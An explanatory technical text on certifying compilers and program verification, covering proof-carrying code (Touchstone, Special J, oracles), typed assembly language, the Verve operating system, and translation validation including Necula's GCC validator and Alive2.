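The policy has a proof rule for reading arrays with four-byte elements. If e : array(τ, l), 0 ≤ i and i < l, then the address e + 4 × i is safe to read. For this read, the precondition gives a0 : array(int, a1), the invariant gives 0 ≤ t0, and the exit test gives t0 < a1. A companion rule establishes that the word at that address has the element type, int, so adding it to the total gives another integer. The remaining conditions follow by simple arithmetic.

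Suppose a bug in the compiler turned the test on line 5 into "if t1 > 0", so that the loop ran once too often. The proof could then assume only t0 ≤ a1, which allows t0 = a1, and the rule for arrays would not apply. The certifier would catch the bug without running the program. If the compiler instead emitted correct code but left t0 ≥ 0 out of the invariant, the prover would again fail, and the system would reject a safe program.

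Two other features of the example could defeat a simple checker. Line 7 changes the index before line 8 reads the array, but the generator has already recorded the address in t1 as an expression in the old index. Also, t1 holds a difference, then an address, then an array element. TIL, the ML compiler from Necula's earlier example, checked types in its intermediate code but had to drop them before assigning registers, because its type system could not describe a register whose type changed within a function. Touchstone's loop invariant omits t1 because no value in t1 is carried from one pass of the loop to the next.

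### Where the missing tests went

To decide whether it can remove a bounds check, Touchstone rewrites the test in the form x − y + c ≥ 0, where c is a constant, and passes it to a small procedure for linear arithmetic. The procedure returns whether the condition is always true, always false or undetermined. If it is undetermined, the compiler keeps the test and treats its outcome as known in the code that follows.

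The lower bound in the array sum needs another analysis, because the program never compares i with zero. The compiler looks for variables that a loop only increases or only decreases. Since i starts at zero and the loop only adds to it, i can never be less than zero. The compiler therefore deletes the lower-bound test and records t0 ≥ 0 in the invariant.

Necula and Lee argue that the prover is certain to succeed, since the compiler has already proved, in effect, every fact that the safety predicate needs. This is true only if the prover is at least as good at arithmetic as the compiler's analyses. They considered this a safe assumption in practice, because theorem provers are usually much stronger than the analyses in a typical compiler. Unlike a person proving existing code, the compiler can also leave a run-time test in when it can't show that an access is safe, and the test supplies the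 missing fact to the proof.

The compiler cannot remove every array-bounds test. When it compiles a function that returns a[i] for any a and i, it cannot tell whether i is in range. Touchstone lets a programmer add a one-line precondition to such a function. The compiler then tests the condition at each call, where it can often show that the test is redundant. In two of Necula and Lee's benchmarks, a string search and a decompression routine from gzip, the array indices come from tables that the program builds as it runs. Proving those accesses safe would require complicated facts about the whole program, and Necula and Lee thought it unreasonable to expect a compiler to find them.

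### How Touchstone performed

Necula and Lee ran eight C programs, including three image filters, a sorting routine and a linear-programming algorithm, on a 175 MHz Alpha workstation. They compared Touchstone with GNU gcc and the manufacturer's C compiler, cc, both with all optimisations on. On average, Touchstone's code ran about 10 percent faster than gcc's and about 12 percent slower than cc's. Touchstone also guaranteed memory safety, while the C compilers did no bounds checking.

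The choice of programs favoured Touchstone somewhat. Necula and Lee preferred programs in which removing bounds checks could make a real difference, and the language ruled out any that used floating-point numbers. They also added preconditions to three programs, which on average shortened running times by 12 percent and made the proofs 12 percent larger. Touchstone did worse than the C compilers on the two programs whose checks it could not remove, and on a copying routine that would have benefited from an optimisation Touchstone lacked.

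The proofs averaged 2.5 times the size of the machine code, a little less than for the packet filters, and the annotations came to another 30 percent. Ordinary file compression roughly halved the size of the proofs. Compiling took 72 percent of the total time and proving 22 percent. The generator and the checker, the only parts a code consumer has to run, took about 3 percent each.

The certifier also helped find bugs in the compiler, because its result for a test program covers every possible run. Necula and Lee wrote the whole optimising compiler in three person-months and credited much of that speed to the certifier. It caught a large number of errors early, and they knew of only one that it had missed.

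They also observed that assigning variables to registers and reordering instructions changed only the variable names in the safety predicate. They could therefore test these steps by comparing the predicate before and after. They suspected that this comparison could become a general test of correctness for such optimisations in any compiler, but had no proof.

### Special J

Java was an obvious next candidate. Java programs are usually distributed as bytecode, portable instructions that the receiving computer checks for type safety and then translates into machine code for speed. *JVM TCB* (Appel and Wang, 2002) identifies the translator as the danger, because a bug there can turn safe bytecode into unsafe machine code that an attacker can exploit.

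Cedilla Systems, a Pittsburgh company whose developers included Necula and Lee, moved the translation to the producer's side. Its compiler, Special J, turns bytecode into machine code for Intel's x86 processors and produces a proof that the code is type-safe under Java's rules. Colby, Lee and Necula (2000), in *A Proof-Carrying Code Architecture for Java*, explain that the proof and annotations sit in an extra section of an ordinary object file, which existing tools can ignore when they link and load the file. To get the guarantee, a host runs its own condition generator and proof checker, then discards the proof and annotations and installs the bare code.

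The producer searches for the proof offline, so the compiler can optimise heavily even where that makes the proof harder to find. The host's share of the work had to be small because some of Cedilla's applications were embedded systems with little memory.

In 2000 the compiler handled a large subset of Java, including objects, exceptions and floating-point arithmetic. It did not yet support threads or dynamic class loading, and it could not remove null-pointer or array-bounds checks. Lee's slides in *Lectures on Proof-Carrying Code* (2004) show that it later removed some of both kinds of check. His example loops over an integer array, src, copying each element into another, dst. The unoptimised loop checks the index against the length of both arrays on every pass. The optimised loop checks it only against the length of dst, because the loop's exit condition already keeps the index within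 src, while nothing in the program relates the two lengths. The compiler also moves the null-pointer checks out of the loop and makes each of them once.

The loop's annotation records the facts that justify these changes: neither array pointer is zero, and the index is less than the length of src. The comparison is unsigned, so it also rules out negative indices, which would be treated as very large numbers and fail the test. Together with the array's type, these facts meet the conditions of the proof rule for reading an array element.

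Lee remarks that the prover only needs to be as smart as the compiler. When a typical compiler computes the address of an array element, it multiplies only by 2, 4 or 8, so a short list of rules covers the arithmetic. People write more inventive code, and its safety may be much harder to prove. A compiler-specific prover would probably not handle code like Necula and Lee's hand-tuned packet filter, which shifted and masked 64 bits at once to find an offset.

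Special J was far larger than the first experiments. Appel and Wang give 33,000 lines of code for the compiler and 9,000 for the prover, none of which the host has to trust. The host does have to trust the condition generator, at 23,000 lines, the axioms, at 700, and the proof checker, at 1,400. The generator had to decode x86 instructions, keep track of the stack and handle Java's classes and exceptions. Lee describes it as a complex program specific to one machine, compiler, source language and safety policy. The axioms described details such as the position of an array's length in memory, and League reports that a fault in one of them went unnoticed for more than three years.

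Cedilla's developers planned a demonstration that ran a graphics program as bytecode on a Java virtual machine, as C code compiled without checks, and as code compiled by Special J. Appel and Wang's impression was that Special J's speed was probably midway between that of a simple Java virtual machine with a non-optimising translator and that of a commercial one with a strong optimiser. They added that a stronger optimiser could, in principle, also produce proofs.

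### Replacing the proof with hints

Proofs larger than the programs they accompany are a serious drawback for downloaded software. In the talk abstract *Oracle-Based Checking of Untrusted Software*, Necula (2001) observed that proofs of Java type safety are very long but mathematically shallow. They repeat the same few kinds of step thousands of times, and at most steps only a few rules could apply.

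Necula and Rahul used this to shrink the certificate. They replaced the proof checker with a small logic interpreter, a program that starts from the formula to be proved and works back towards known facts by applying the consumer's proof rules. When more than one rule fits, a bad choice leads to a dead end, so an ordinary prover would try the options one after another. The producer has already found a proof, so it sends a string of bits called an *oracle*, and the interpreter reads the next bits whenever it has to choose a rule.

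In the array sum, for instance, the interpreter must show that a0 + 4 × t0 is safe to read. It looks for rules whose conclusion has that form. If only the rule for arrays fits, it applies that rule without reading anything from the oracle. If a rule for the fields of records also fits, one bit from the oracle tells it which to apply. The rule for arrays leaves three smaller formulas, which the interpreter proves in the same way. A fully written proof must name the rule at every step and spell out the formulas involved, just as the LF rule for "and" takes two formulas as well as their proofs. The interpreter can work out most of this itself because it always has the formula it is proving.

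A false oracle cannot make the consumer accept a formula that has no proof, because the interpreter applies only the consumer's rules, whatever the oracle's bits are. At worst, wrong bits lead the interpreter to a dead end, and the consumer rejects the program.

Necula and Rahul measured oracles for machine code compiled from Java and found that they averaged 12 percent of the code's size, which they described as a thirtyfold improvement on earlier proof representations. In the talk, Necula gave 15 percent and said the system could handle Java programs of up to 100,000 lines. An oracle's length also depends on how hard the property is to prove. It is short if the rules leave few choices, but a property that needs a long and inventive argument requires more bits unless the producer does more of the work in some other form.

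The proof sizes reported in this period are hard to reconcile. A thirtyfold reduction to 12 percent of code size implies that the older proofs were about 3.6 times the size of the code, but Colby and colleagues had reported proofs of only 10 to 40 percent for Cedilla's system in 2000. The figures probably come from different proof encodings, so the factor of 30 may overstate the gain over the best alternative at the time. Colby and colleagues also expected the new technique to reduce proofs to between 5 and 10 percent, which was a little optimistic. Still, a download that grows by 12 or 15 percent is much easier to accept than one that more than triples.

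### Safe code with the wrong answer

Touchstone's proof for the array sum shows that the function reads only within the array and returns an integer, but not that the integer is the sum. If a bug made the compiler set t0 to 1 on line 2, the function would skip the first element, but every condition in the safety predicate would still have a proof.

To keep checking simple, Necula and Lee had their compiler prove only that its output is type-safe. Translation validation has the more ambitious aim of confirming that the output behaves as the source program allows. They reported that the great majority of compiler bugs produced unsafe code in at least one test case. This is plausible for errors in register assignment or address arithmetic, since a wrong register usually holds a value of the wrong type. But the observation covers only accidental errors in one compiler. A hostile producer can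 easily write a type-safe program that computes something harmful, and a certifying compiler will supply a valid proof for it.

The consumer also has to check what the proof assumes. The typing specification arrives with the code, and the precondition of the array sum is true only if the caller passes the real length in a1. When one certified function calls another, the generator requires a proof that the precondition holds. When the consumer calls a function directly, it must compare the stated precondition with what it will pass. Otherwise a producer could declare that a1 is at most the length of the array, and the code could receive a larger number and read beyond the end even though its proof is valid.

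A certifying compiler can prove type safety with little extra work because every program that its source language accepts is type-safe. Other properties, such as a limit on memory use or a rule about which files a program may open, do not follow from the language's types, so the compiler has no ready argument to turn into a proof. Cedilla's developers wanted to extend their policy to execution time and memory. A few years later, Lee described a logic in which a consumer could state many such policies, but his group still used Special J to produce its certificates, which covered only type safety. He listed how to generate certificates for the other policies as an open question.

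## Typed assembly language

Touchstone annotates loops mostly with the types of registers, and its certifier turns these annotations into a logical proof. Typed assembly language (TAL) does not use such a proof. The compiler writes types into the assembly code, and a type checker accepts the code only if every instruction is legal for the types of the values it uses. Morrisett, Walker and colleagues (1998), in *From system F to Typed Assembly Language*, defined such a language for an idealised processor and showed how to translate a small functional language into it.

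TAL relies mainly on its rule for jumps. A label is a named place in the code that a jump can lead to. In TAL, each label lists registers and the type of value each must hold. The checker allows a jump only if the registers' current types match the label's list.

### A loop with typed labels

In *TALx86*, Morrisett, Crary and colleagues applied the idea to Intel's 32-bit x86 processors. One of their examples sums the integers from 1 to n. The caller puts n in register ecx and the return address in ebp, and the function leaves the result in eax. B4 is the type of four-byte integers. The type {eax: B4} describes code that may run only when eax holds such an integer, so "ebp: {eax: B4}" means ebp holds the address of such code.

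| Line | Label or instruction | Effect | What the checker confirms |
|---|---|---|---|
| | sum: {ecx: B4, ebp: {eax: B4}} | | assumes these types |
| 1 | mov eax, ecx | i = n | ecx is B4, so eax becomes B4 |
| 2 | inc eax | add one to i | eax is an integer |
| 3 | mov ebx, 0 | s = 0 | ebx becomes B4 |
| 4 | jmp test | go to test | eax, ebx and ebp have the types that test requires |
| | body: {eax: B4, ebx: B4, ebp: {eax: B4}} | | assumes these types |
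| 5 | add ebx, eax | add i to s | both are integers, and the types match the next label |
| | test: {eax: B4, ebx: B4, ebp: {eax: B4}} | | assumes these types |
| 6 | dec eax | subtract one from i | eax is an integer |
| 7 | cmp eax, 0 | compare i with 0 | eax is an integer |
| 8 | jg body | repeat if i > 0 | the types match those at body |
| 9 | mov eax, ebx | result = s | ebx is B4, so eax is B4 |
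| 10 | jmp ebp | return | ebp requires an integer in eax |

The types at body and test serve as the loop invariant, so the checker goes through each labelled block only once, starting from the types on its label. It computes no verification condition and needs no prover.

If a compiler bug dropped line 3, ebx would have no known type at line 4, and the checker would reject the code. It would also reject an instruction that added one to ebp, because arithmetic on a code address could produce an address that is not the start of any block. But if the bug dropped line 9, the function would return its loop counter instead of the sum, and the code would still pass because eax would still hold an integer.

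In typed assembly language (TAL), each register has a type at each point in the program, so it can hold an integer on one line and a pointer on the next. The types of the ML compiler TIL could not express this.

### Return addresses and saved registers

Most functions receive their return address on the stack rather than in a register. The stack is a region of memory that grows with each call. Under the usual C convention on x86, the caller pushes the arguments onto it and then the return address. TAL describes a stack as a list of types. If se is the empty stack, then B4::B4::se is a stack of two integers.

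A label for the summing function could demand a stack that contains exactly a return address and one integer, but then only a caller with nothing else on its stack could use the function. The solution is a polymorphic type, which contains a variable that can stand for anything of the right sort. With ρ standing for any stack, the function's type becomes:

∀ρ. {esp: sptr {eax: B4, esp: sptr B4::ρ}::B4::ρ}

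The register esp points to the top of the stack, and "sptr" is the type of such a pointer. The whole type means that, for any ρ, the function may run when the stack holds a return address, then an integer, then ρ. The return address requires an integer in eax and a stack that holds the integer argument and then ρ, so the function must remove only the return address from the stack.

Suppose the caller stores 42 on the stack for its own use, pushes 10 as the argument, and calls the function with ρ set to B4::se. The checker examined the function's code with ρ unspecified, and it rejects any instruction that reads or overwrites a part of the stack whose type is unknown. The caller's 42 is therefore untouched when the function returns. Recursion works the same way, with each call setting ρ to a longer stack that contains the previous ρ.

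A type variable can also protect a register that a function must restore before it returns. For example, the function's type can give ebp the unknown type α on entry, while the return address requires a value of type α in ebp. The function may save the original value on the stack and use ebp for something else, but no instruction can make a new value of type α, so the function must put the original back before it returns. Necula and Lee's 1996 packet filters protected the kernel's registers more simply, because the filters had no way to refer to them.

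The 1998 version of typed assembly language had no stack, and it used the heap, the memory that programs allocate as they run, for data that would normally go on a stack. *Stack-based typed assembly language* (Morrisett, Crary and colleagues, 2002) added a limited form of stack allocation, and the x86 version builds on it.

### From a functional language to registers

The source language of the 1998 paper is System F, a small functional language that theorists use as a model of polymorphism. In a functional language, a program can pass functions as values. The compiler translates a System F program to assembly code in stages, and each stage translates the types along with the program.

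The example is a function that adds n to its argument m, where n is a variable from the surrounding program. In the table, ⟨…⟩ is the type of a record in memory, and "void" marks code that never returns.

| Stage | What changes | Type of the function |
|---|---|---|
| Source program | | int → int |
| Continuation-passing style | The function takes an extra argument, the code to run next, and jumps to it instead of returning | (int, int → void) → void |
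| Closure conversion | A record holds n, and the function becomes a pair of code and record | ∃α. ⟨(α, int, K) → void, α⟩ |
| Hoisting | The code, which now refers to no outside variables, moves to the top level and gets a label | the same |
| Allocation | Separate instructions allocate each record and fill in its fields | the same, with a flag on each field |
| Code generation | Variables become registers | code label: {r1: ⟨int⟩, r2: int, r3: K} |

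K is the type of the code to run next, which is also a pair after closure conversion. TAL needs no special type for return addresses because the first stage turns "return" into a jump to code that expects an integer, so a return address is an ordinary code label.

The pair of code and record is called a *closure*. Its type is an *existential type*, written with ∃α ("for some type α"), which hides part of its contents. Two functions of type int → int may keep different data in their records, say an integer in one and a list in the other, yet a program must be able to store both closures in the same array. Hiding the record's type behind α gives them the same type. When code opens a closure, the type guarantees only that the record is of the kind the code pointer expects, so the only useful thing to do with the record is pass it to that closure's code. Each opened closure gets its own unknown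 type, so the checker rejects a program that passes one closure's record to another's code. Without that restriction, a function could treat an integer as the address of a list.

Each stage of compilation turns a well-typed program into another well-typed program, so a type-correct source program always compiles to type-correct assembly code. A correct compiler's output therefore never fails the check. The consumer runs the checker directly on the assembly code, so it does not rely on this property.

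### New memory

When a program allocates memory for a pair of values, the memory still contains whatever bits were there before. If a field has a pointer type, a program that read the field before initializing it would treat those leftover bits as an address. The pair's type therefore needs a flag for each field that records whether the program has initialized it.

In TALx86, a field's flag is u for uninitialised, r for read-only, w for write-only or rw for both. When a program allocates a pair of integers, the checker treats the result as a pointer to [B4 u, B4 u]. Storing 3 in the first field changes the pair's type to [B4 rw, B4 u], and storing 4 in the second changes it to [B4 rw, B4 rw]. The checker rejects any read of a field marked u. The program can fill the fields in any order and can pass the pointer to another function before filling them all.

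Two registers may hold the same pointer. If the program copies the pointer from eax to ecx and then fills the first field through eax, the type of ecx still marks that field as uninitialised. A second store through ecx is safe, because it must also store an integer. A read through ecx would also be safe, but the checker rejects it because it does not track which registers hold the same address. Morrisett and colleagues chose to give up some optimisations rather than complicate the type system further.

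### Progress and preservation

The safety theorem for TAL concerns an abstract machine whose state consists of a heap, the registers and the instructions still to run. The machine is *stuck* if it has not finished and no rule lets it take another step. It gets stuck if it tries to jump to an integer, load from something that isn't a pointer, or read an uninitialised field. According to the theorem, a program that passes the type checker never gets stuck. The proof has two halves:

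- *Progress*: a well-typed state has either finished or can take a step.
- *Preservation*: if a well-typed state takes a step, the new state is also well-typed.

Progress and preservation together cover a run of any length. A program starts in a well-typed state, so it can take a next step by progress. The resulting state is well-typed by preservation, so the same reasoning applies again.

Before accepting an instruction that loads an integer field through a pointer in r1, the checker confirms that r1 has the type of a pointer to a record with that field filled in. Progress holds for the load because, in a well-typed state, r1 holds the address of such a record, so the machine can execute the instruction. Preservation holds because the field contains an integer, so the destination register receives a value of the type that the checker assigned to it. For a jump, progress holds because the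 register contains a code label. Preservation holds because the current registers match the register types listed for the label, and the block at that label passed the check under the same list.

Necula's 1997 safety proof has the same structure as TAL's, but in his system each program also needs its own proof that its verification condition is true. In TAL, the theorem about the type system covers every program that type-checks. Neither theorem guarantees that a program terminates.

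The theorem applies to the idealised language. The TALx86 paper describes a much more elaborate type system informally, so confidence in the x86 version depends partly on how faithfully its developers extended the original rules.

### Popcorn and the trouble with arrays

To test TALx86 on something closer to ordinary software, Morrisett and colleagues designed Popcorn, a safe language that looks like C. It leaves out pointer arithmetic, casts and the operator that takes a variable's address, and adds tagged unions, exceptions and polymorphic functions. The compiler produces a file of annotated assembly code and interface files that list the types of the values the code imports and exports. One tool type-checks each file separately, and another checks that the files are consistent about shared values before an ordinary assembler and linker build the program. The program also includes a garbage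 collector and a small run-time library, which the checker does not examine. To show that TALx86 was not tied to Popcorn, they also wrote a compiler for a small part of Scheme, a functional language without static types.

Type annotations can be bulky. The type of a function that applies another function to every element of a list takes eleven lines in full. Named abbreviations for recurring patterns, such as the calling convention, reduce it to three and make checking faster. The compiler can also omit the types on labels that only forward jumps can reach, in which case the checker checks the block again for each jump to it. This saves space but can slow checking, because a program with k unannotated branch-and-rejoin points in a row may have 2<sup>k</sup> paths to check. A sensible compiler therefore keeps some of these annotations. The TALx86 paper gives no measurements of annotation size,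 checking time or speed of the compiled code.

Arrays were the hardest part, since a program often computes an array's length and the index only at run time. TALx86 uses *singleton types*, which describe a single value. A register of type S(5) holds the number 5, and a register of type S(s), where s is a type variable, holds the number that s stands for. The type array(s, B4) describes an array of s integers. An instruction that reads an element must receive the array, an index and a register of type S(s) for the same s, so a program cannot pass the wrong length. Popcorn stores an array as a record that contains the length followed by the elements. The record has an existential type, which means that for some s, the first word equals s and s integers follow.

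The array read instruction is a short fixed sequence that compares the index with the array's length, stops the program if the index is out of range, and otherwise loads the element. The sequence cannot be split, so an optimiser cannot remove the comparison. Touchstone, at around the same time, removed many of these comparisons.

Removing array bounds checks in TAL requires types that can express inequalities. Hongwei Xi and Frank Pfenning showed how to do this in a high-level language in 1998 with *dependent types*, which are types that mention values. Xi and Robert Harper then applied the approach to assembly code in *A Dependently Typed Assembly Language* (2001). In the array sum from the previous section, the label at the top of the loop could require that a0 has type array(n, B4), a1 has type S(n) and t0 has type S(i), with 0 ≤ i. After the exit test, the checker can also use the fact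 that i < n, so it can accept a read without a bounds check. Before accepting the jump back to the label, it must confirm that 0 ≤ i + 1.

These arithmetic conditions also appear in Touchstone's safety predicate. A checker that handles them must either solve inequalities itself or receive proofs of them, so TAL becomes more like proof-carrying code as its type system becomes more expressive.

### What types give up

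With ordinary types, the compiler produces the evidence by preserving variables' types through every stage of compilation, and the checker does not have to search for a proof. The types can also prevent code from accessing the contents of a closure's record, or of a data type that a programmer has declared private, even when the access would not violate memory safety.

The drawback is that the designer of the type system fixes the property in advance. For example, the policy for the kernel's process table in the first section lets a program write the data word only if the tag is not zero, and TALx86 has no type for a word whose writability depends on its neighbour's contents. Under proof-carrying code, the kernel's designer can state that rule in the precondition without changing the logic, but TAL would need a new type, rules for it and an extended safety proof. Necula and Lee's packet filter,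 which shifts and masks 64 bits to find an offset, would need a bounds check in TAL on every read at such an offset, because the simple types do not record the arithmetical relation that makes the offset legal. The difference is smaller in practice, because the proofs that compilers generated in this period mostly established type safety too. Morrisett and colleagues argued that even a system as expressive as proof-carrying code needs good type abstractions.

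### A C# compiler and an operating system

Popcorn and System F are small languages, but Condit, Chen and colleagues (2008), in *Type-Preserving Compilation for Large-Scale Optimizing Object-Oriented Compilers*, preserved types through a large, heavily optimising compiler. They also checked much of the interface between compiled code and its run-time system. Method calls in object-oriented languages add a difficulty. To call a method, the compiled code loads a table of method addresses from the object, loads an address from the table, and calls the code at that address with the object as an argument. The call is safe only if the table came from that same object, since a subclass's method may use fields that other objects lack. The types must express this connection without adding work at run time, and must be simple enough for compiler writers who are not type theorists to understand.

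In 2010, Yang and Hawblitzel's *Safe to the Last Instruction* described an operating system called Verve, built with Bartok, a compiler that translates C# to typed x86 code. They report that Bartok's code had performed competitively on large benchmarks. They wanted to verify every instruction that runs after the computer boots, including those in the garbage collector and device drivers, but typed assembly language (TAL) could not verify all of them. For instance, a garbage collector moves objects of every type as plain machine words, and code that switches between threads replaces the whole stack.

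Verve therefore has two layers. The kernel and applications are written in C#, and a TAL checker verifies their compiled code. Below them is the Nucleus, about 1,400 instructions in 20 functions that handle memory, stacks, interrupts and devices. Yang and Hawblitzel wrote preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants for the Nucleus by hand, and the program verifier Boogie, using the SMT solver Z3, checked the code against them.

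The TAL checker assumes that a field of type "integer" contains an integer, and the proof about the Nucleus shows that the garbage collector preserves this property. The Nucleus, in turn, can rely only on what the TAL checker guarantees. The types do not ensure that the kernel has left its interrupt-handling stack in the right state, so the Nucleus tests this when an interrupt arrives and halts the machine if the state is wrong. The types do catch some kernel errors, such as an attempt to return from the kernel's entry point. The entry point is at the bottom of a stack and has nowhere to return to, so its type contains no return address, and the checker rejects any code that tries to return.

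| Measure | Verve |
|---|---|
| Trusted specification | 1,185 lines |
| Nucleus code with annotations | about 4,300 or 4,900 lines, depending on the garbage collector |
| Time to verify the Nucleus with both collectors | 272 seconds, of which 33 for everything except the collectors |
| Switching to another thread and back with semaphores | 216 processor cycles |
| Design, implementation and verification | 9 person-months |

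On the same hardware, Linux took 2,390 cycles for the thread switch and Windows 3,554, though Yang and Hawblitzel point out that both support far more features. Verve ran on one processor, could not load new code while running, lacked the standard C# library and turned off interrupts during garbage collection. Its proofs did not cover termination. The 9 person-months of work also proved less than the 20 person-years spent on the proofs for seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose C code its developers proved correct in Isabelle. Verve's proofs show that the Nucleus is correct, but they show only that the kernel above it is type-safe, so a scheduler that never ran one of its threads would pass. The typed layer saves labour because it can grow without anyone writing more proofs, provided the Nucleus already offers the functions it needs.

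Verve's trusted computing base includes the two checkers, the assembler, the linker and the boot loader, but none of the compilers. After Yang and Hawblitzel removed an unverified debugging component, which had caused more bugs than it fixed, they encountered only one bug that broke the guarantees. That bug arose when Bartok wrote an object file directly and left out information that the linker needed to adjust the return addresses in a table, which the garbage collector uses to traverse the stacks. The TAL checker accepted the file, but the table was wrong in the finished system.

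## Translation validation

*Translation validation* can catch errors that type safety misses, such as an array sum that skips the first element. Each time the compiler runs, a separate program called a validator compares the output with the input and tries to show that the output does only what the input allows.

### One run of a code generator

Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman introduced the method in their 1998 paper *Translation Validation*. They argued that proving a whole compiler correct is extremely complex and that even a minor revision means redoing the proof, which tends to freeze the compiler's design. A validator instead compares the input and output of a single run, regardless of how the compiler produced the output.

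Their compiler translated SIGNAL, a language for embedded control systems, into C. One of their SIGNAL programs reads a number, outputs it, and counts down to 1 before reading the next. In SIGNAL, all variables take their new values at the same instant, and a variable may have no value in a given step. The C program carries out each step as a series of assignments and uses Boolean variables to record which SIGNAL variables have a value.

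Most intermediate states of the C program match nothing in the SIGNAL program, so the validator compares the two at only one point in the C loop. It uses a *refinement mapping*, a rule that turns each state of the C program into a state of the SIGNAL program. If the C program's starting state maps to a permitted SIGNAL starting state, and each C step maps to a permitted SIGNAL step or to no step at all, then every run of the C program corresponds to a run that the SIGNAL program allows.

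Pnueli and colleagues split the validator in two. An analyser searches for a proof that the two programs agree, and writes out either a proof script or a run on which they differ. A proof checker, simple enough to verify almost by reading it, then checks the script. The analyser could work out the mapping between the programs automatically because the code generator always produced the same kind of program, an endless loop whose body went through the same stages in the same order. The output of an optimising compiler for an ordinary language is much less regular.

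### An index becomes a pointer

Compilers often rewrite a loop that indexes an array so that it advances a pointer instead, which saves a multiplication on each iteration. The code below shows two versions of the array sum from the section on certifying compilers. Compiler writers call the program before a change the *source* and the program after it the *target*, even when both are in the compiler's internal language.

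| Stage | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Start | s = 0; i = 0 | t = 0; p = a; e = a + 4n |
| Top of the loop | if i ≥ n, return s | if p = e, return t |
| Body | s = s + word at a + 4i; i = i + 1 | t = t + word at p; p = p + 4 |

The target has no i and the source has no p, so a validator needs a *simulation relation*. This pairs points in the source with points in the target and lists, for each pair, the conditions that connect the two states. Here one pair is enough, the top of each loop, with these conditions:

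s = t ∧ p = a + 4i ∧ e = a + 4n ∧ 0 ≤ i ≤ n

The contents of memory must also be the same in both programs. We assume that n is not negative and that the array fits in memory, so no address wraps around.

| Moment | What the validator must show | Why it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Entering the loop | the relation holds | s, t and i are 0, p is a, and n is not negative |
| Testing for the end | i ≥ n exactly when p = e | i is at most n, so i ≥ n means i = n, and a + 4i equals a + 4n only in that case |
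| Completing a pass | the relation holds for the new values | both programs read the same address and add the same word; p + 4 = a + 4(i + 1); i was less than n, so i + 1 ≤ n |
| Returning | s = t | it is part of the relation |

The relation holds when the two programs reach their loops, and every iteration preserves it. The loop tests also agree each time, so both loops stop after the same number of iterations. By induction, the programs return the same sum for an array of any length.

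The translation assumes that n is not negative. If n is −1, the source returns 0. In the target, p starts at a and e at a − 4, so the exit test fails and the loop reads memory that may lie outside the array. The validator cannot show that the relation holds on entry, and n = −1 is a concrete counterexample. The compiler must either establish that n is not negative before making this change or add a test in front of the loop.

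### A validator for GCC

The compiler is the most reliable source of a simulation relation because it made the changes. In *Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler*, Necula (2000) investigated how much a validator could check without the compiler's help. He used an unmodified version of GCC, the GNU C compiler, which can write out its internal form of a program after each of up to 13 passes. His validator compared each version with the one before. It counted two runs as equivalent if they made the same function calls with the same arguments and memory contents, and returned the same value with the same memory.

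The validator inferred the relation in stages. It first ran each straight-line block of code with symbols instead of numbers. If two blocks both return (5 + i) + (i × 5), symbolic evaluation gives the same expression for each, even if they use different registers and compute their intermediate results in a different order. This handles many of the changes made by register allocation and instruction scheduling.

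The validator then matched branches in the target to branches in the source. It scored possible matches by comparing function calls, GCC's instruction serial numbers, and the line numbers GCC keeps for debugging. Matched branches and returns gave equations between the two programs' variables. The validator solved these and worked backwards through the function to the start.

Necula ran it while GCC compiled its own source code, 5,909 functions in all, and then the Linux kernel. These are the results for GCC:

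| | Branch optimisation | Common subexpressions | Loops | Register allocation | Scheduling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures to match a branch | 1.2% | 1.5% | 3.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Equations left unsolved | 1.3% | 3.5% | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Validation time (minutes) | 8.4 | 7.3 | 17.3 | 9.9 | 8.8 |

Each failure in the first two rows can raise a false alarm, in which the validator rejects a correct compilation. For some optimisations, the validator raised false alarms on about 10 percent of functions. Many of the unsolved equations probably came from wrong branch matches, which produce equations with no solution. The method's design also kept it from handling one of GCC's four kinds of loop unrolling and limited its relations to equalities. It would probably have raised a false alarm on the pointer loop above, where the two exit tests agree only because i ≤ n.

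The validator also found two bugs that Necula already knew about in an older version of GCC, one in register allocation and one in loop unrolling. For the unrolling bug, it reported three false alarms along with the real error in a program of only 100 lines. Necula wrote that he would have to reduce the false alarms, especially for loops, before anyone could use the tool in practice. Validating a pass took about four times as long as the pass itself. The validator had 10,500 lines of code, about as many as one GCC pass.

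A validator must implement the same algebraic rules as the compiler it checks, because it will raise a false alarm on any correct rewrite that depends on a rule it lacks. It can still be much smaller than the compiler, since it does not have to work out which rewrites are worth making.

### Undefined behaviour

In Necula's main example, a loop writes g × i + 3 into element i of an array, where g is a global variable, and the compiler moves the read of g out of the loop. The two versions would behave differently if a write past the end of the array changed g. The validator still accepts the change because a write outside an array is *undefined behaviour* in C, meaning the language places no requirement on what the program then does.

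Signed overflow works the same way. Suppose x is a 32-bit signed integer and a compiler replaces the test x + 1 > x with "true". At x = 2,147,483,647, the processor's addition wraps around to −2,147,483,648, so the original test would be false if the processor carried it out literally. The rewrite changes the answer only for this input, and it is legal because C leaves signed overflow undefined, which allows any outcome.

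A test for equality would reject this rewrite, so validators for real compilers test for *refinement*, which requires that everything the target can do on a given input is something the source allows on that input. Unlike equality, refinement is not symmetric. The reverse rewrite, from "true" to x + 1 > x, would be wrong if the new addition had the same undefined overflow, because a program that was true for every input would then be undefined for the largest value of x.

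Lopes and Regehr, in *Alive2 Part 1*, give a similar example with division. In LLVM, a framework that C, C++, Rust and Swift compilers use, dividing by zero is undefined. A function that returns 8888 when the divisor is zero, and the quotient otherwise, can therefore validly replace a plain division, but not vice versa. Lopes and Regehr point out that compilers routinely narrow a program's permitted behaviour like this, so a validator must take refinement into account.

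### Alive2

LLVM's optimisations work on its intermediate representation (IR), a typed language between source languages and machine code. *Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes a validator that takes an IR function before and after optimisation and uses the SMT solver Z3 to check whether the second version refines the first. The validator works with the existing compiler and requires no hints from it.

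For each register, Alive2 builds two formulas, one for the value and one that is true if the value is *poison*. LLVM uses poison to mark the result of an operation such as a signed addition that has overflowed. Further arithmetic on poison gives poison, and branching on it is undefined behaviour. Deferring undefined behaviour lets the compiler, for example, move an addition out of a loop even if it might overflow, as long as the program never depends on the result.

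In IR, an addition with undefined signed overflow carries a flag, nsw, for "no signed wrap". For the rewrite of x + 1 > x to "true", the source is poison when x = 2<sup>31</sup> − 1, and the target never is. The solver looks for a counterexample, an x for which the source is not poison and the target gives a different answer:

x ≠ 2<sup>31</sup> − 1 ∧ ¬(x + 1 > x)

No 32-bit value satisfies this, so the rewrite is a refinement. Without the flag on the addition, the first condition would disappear and the solver would find x = 2<sup>31</sup> − 1.

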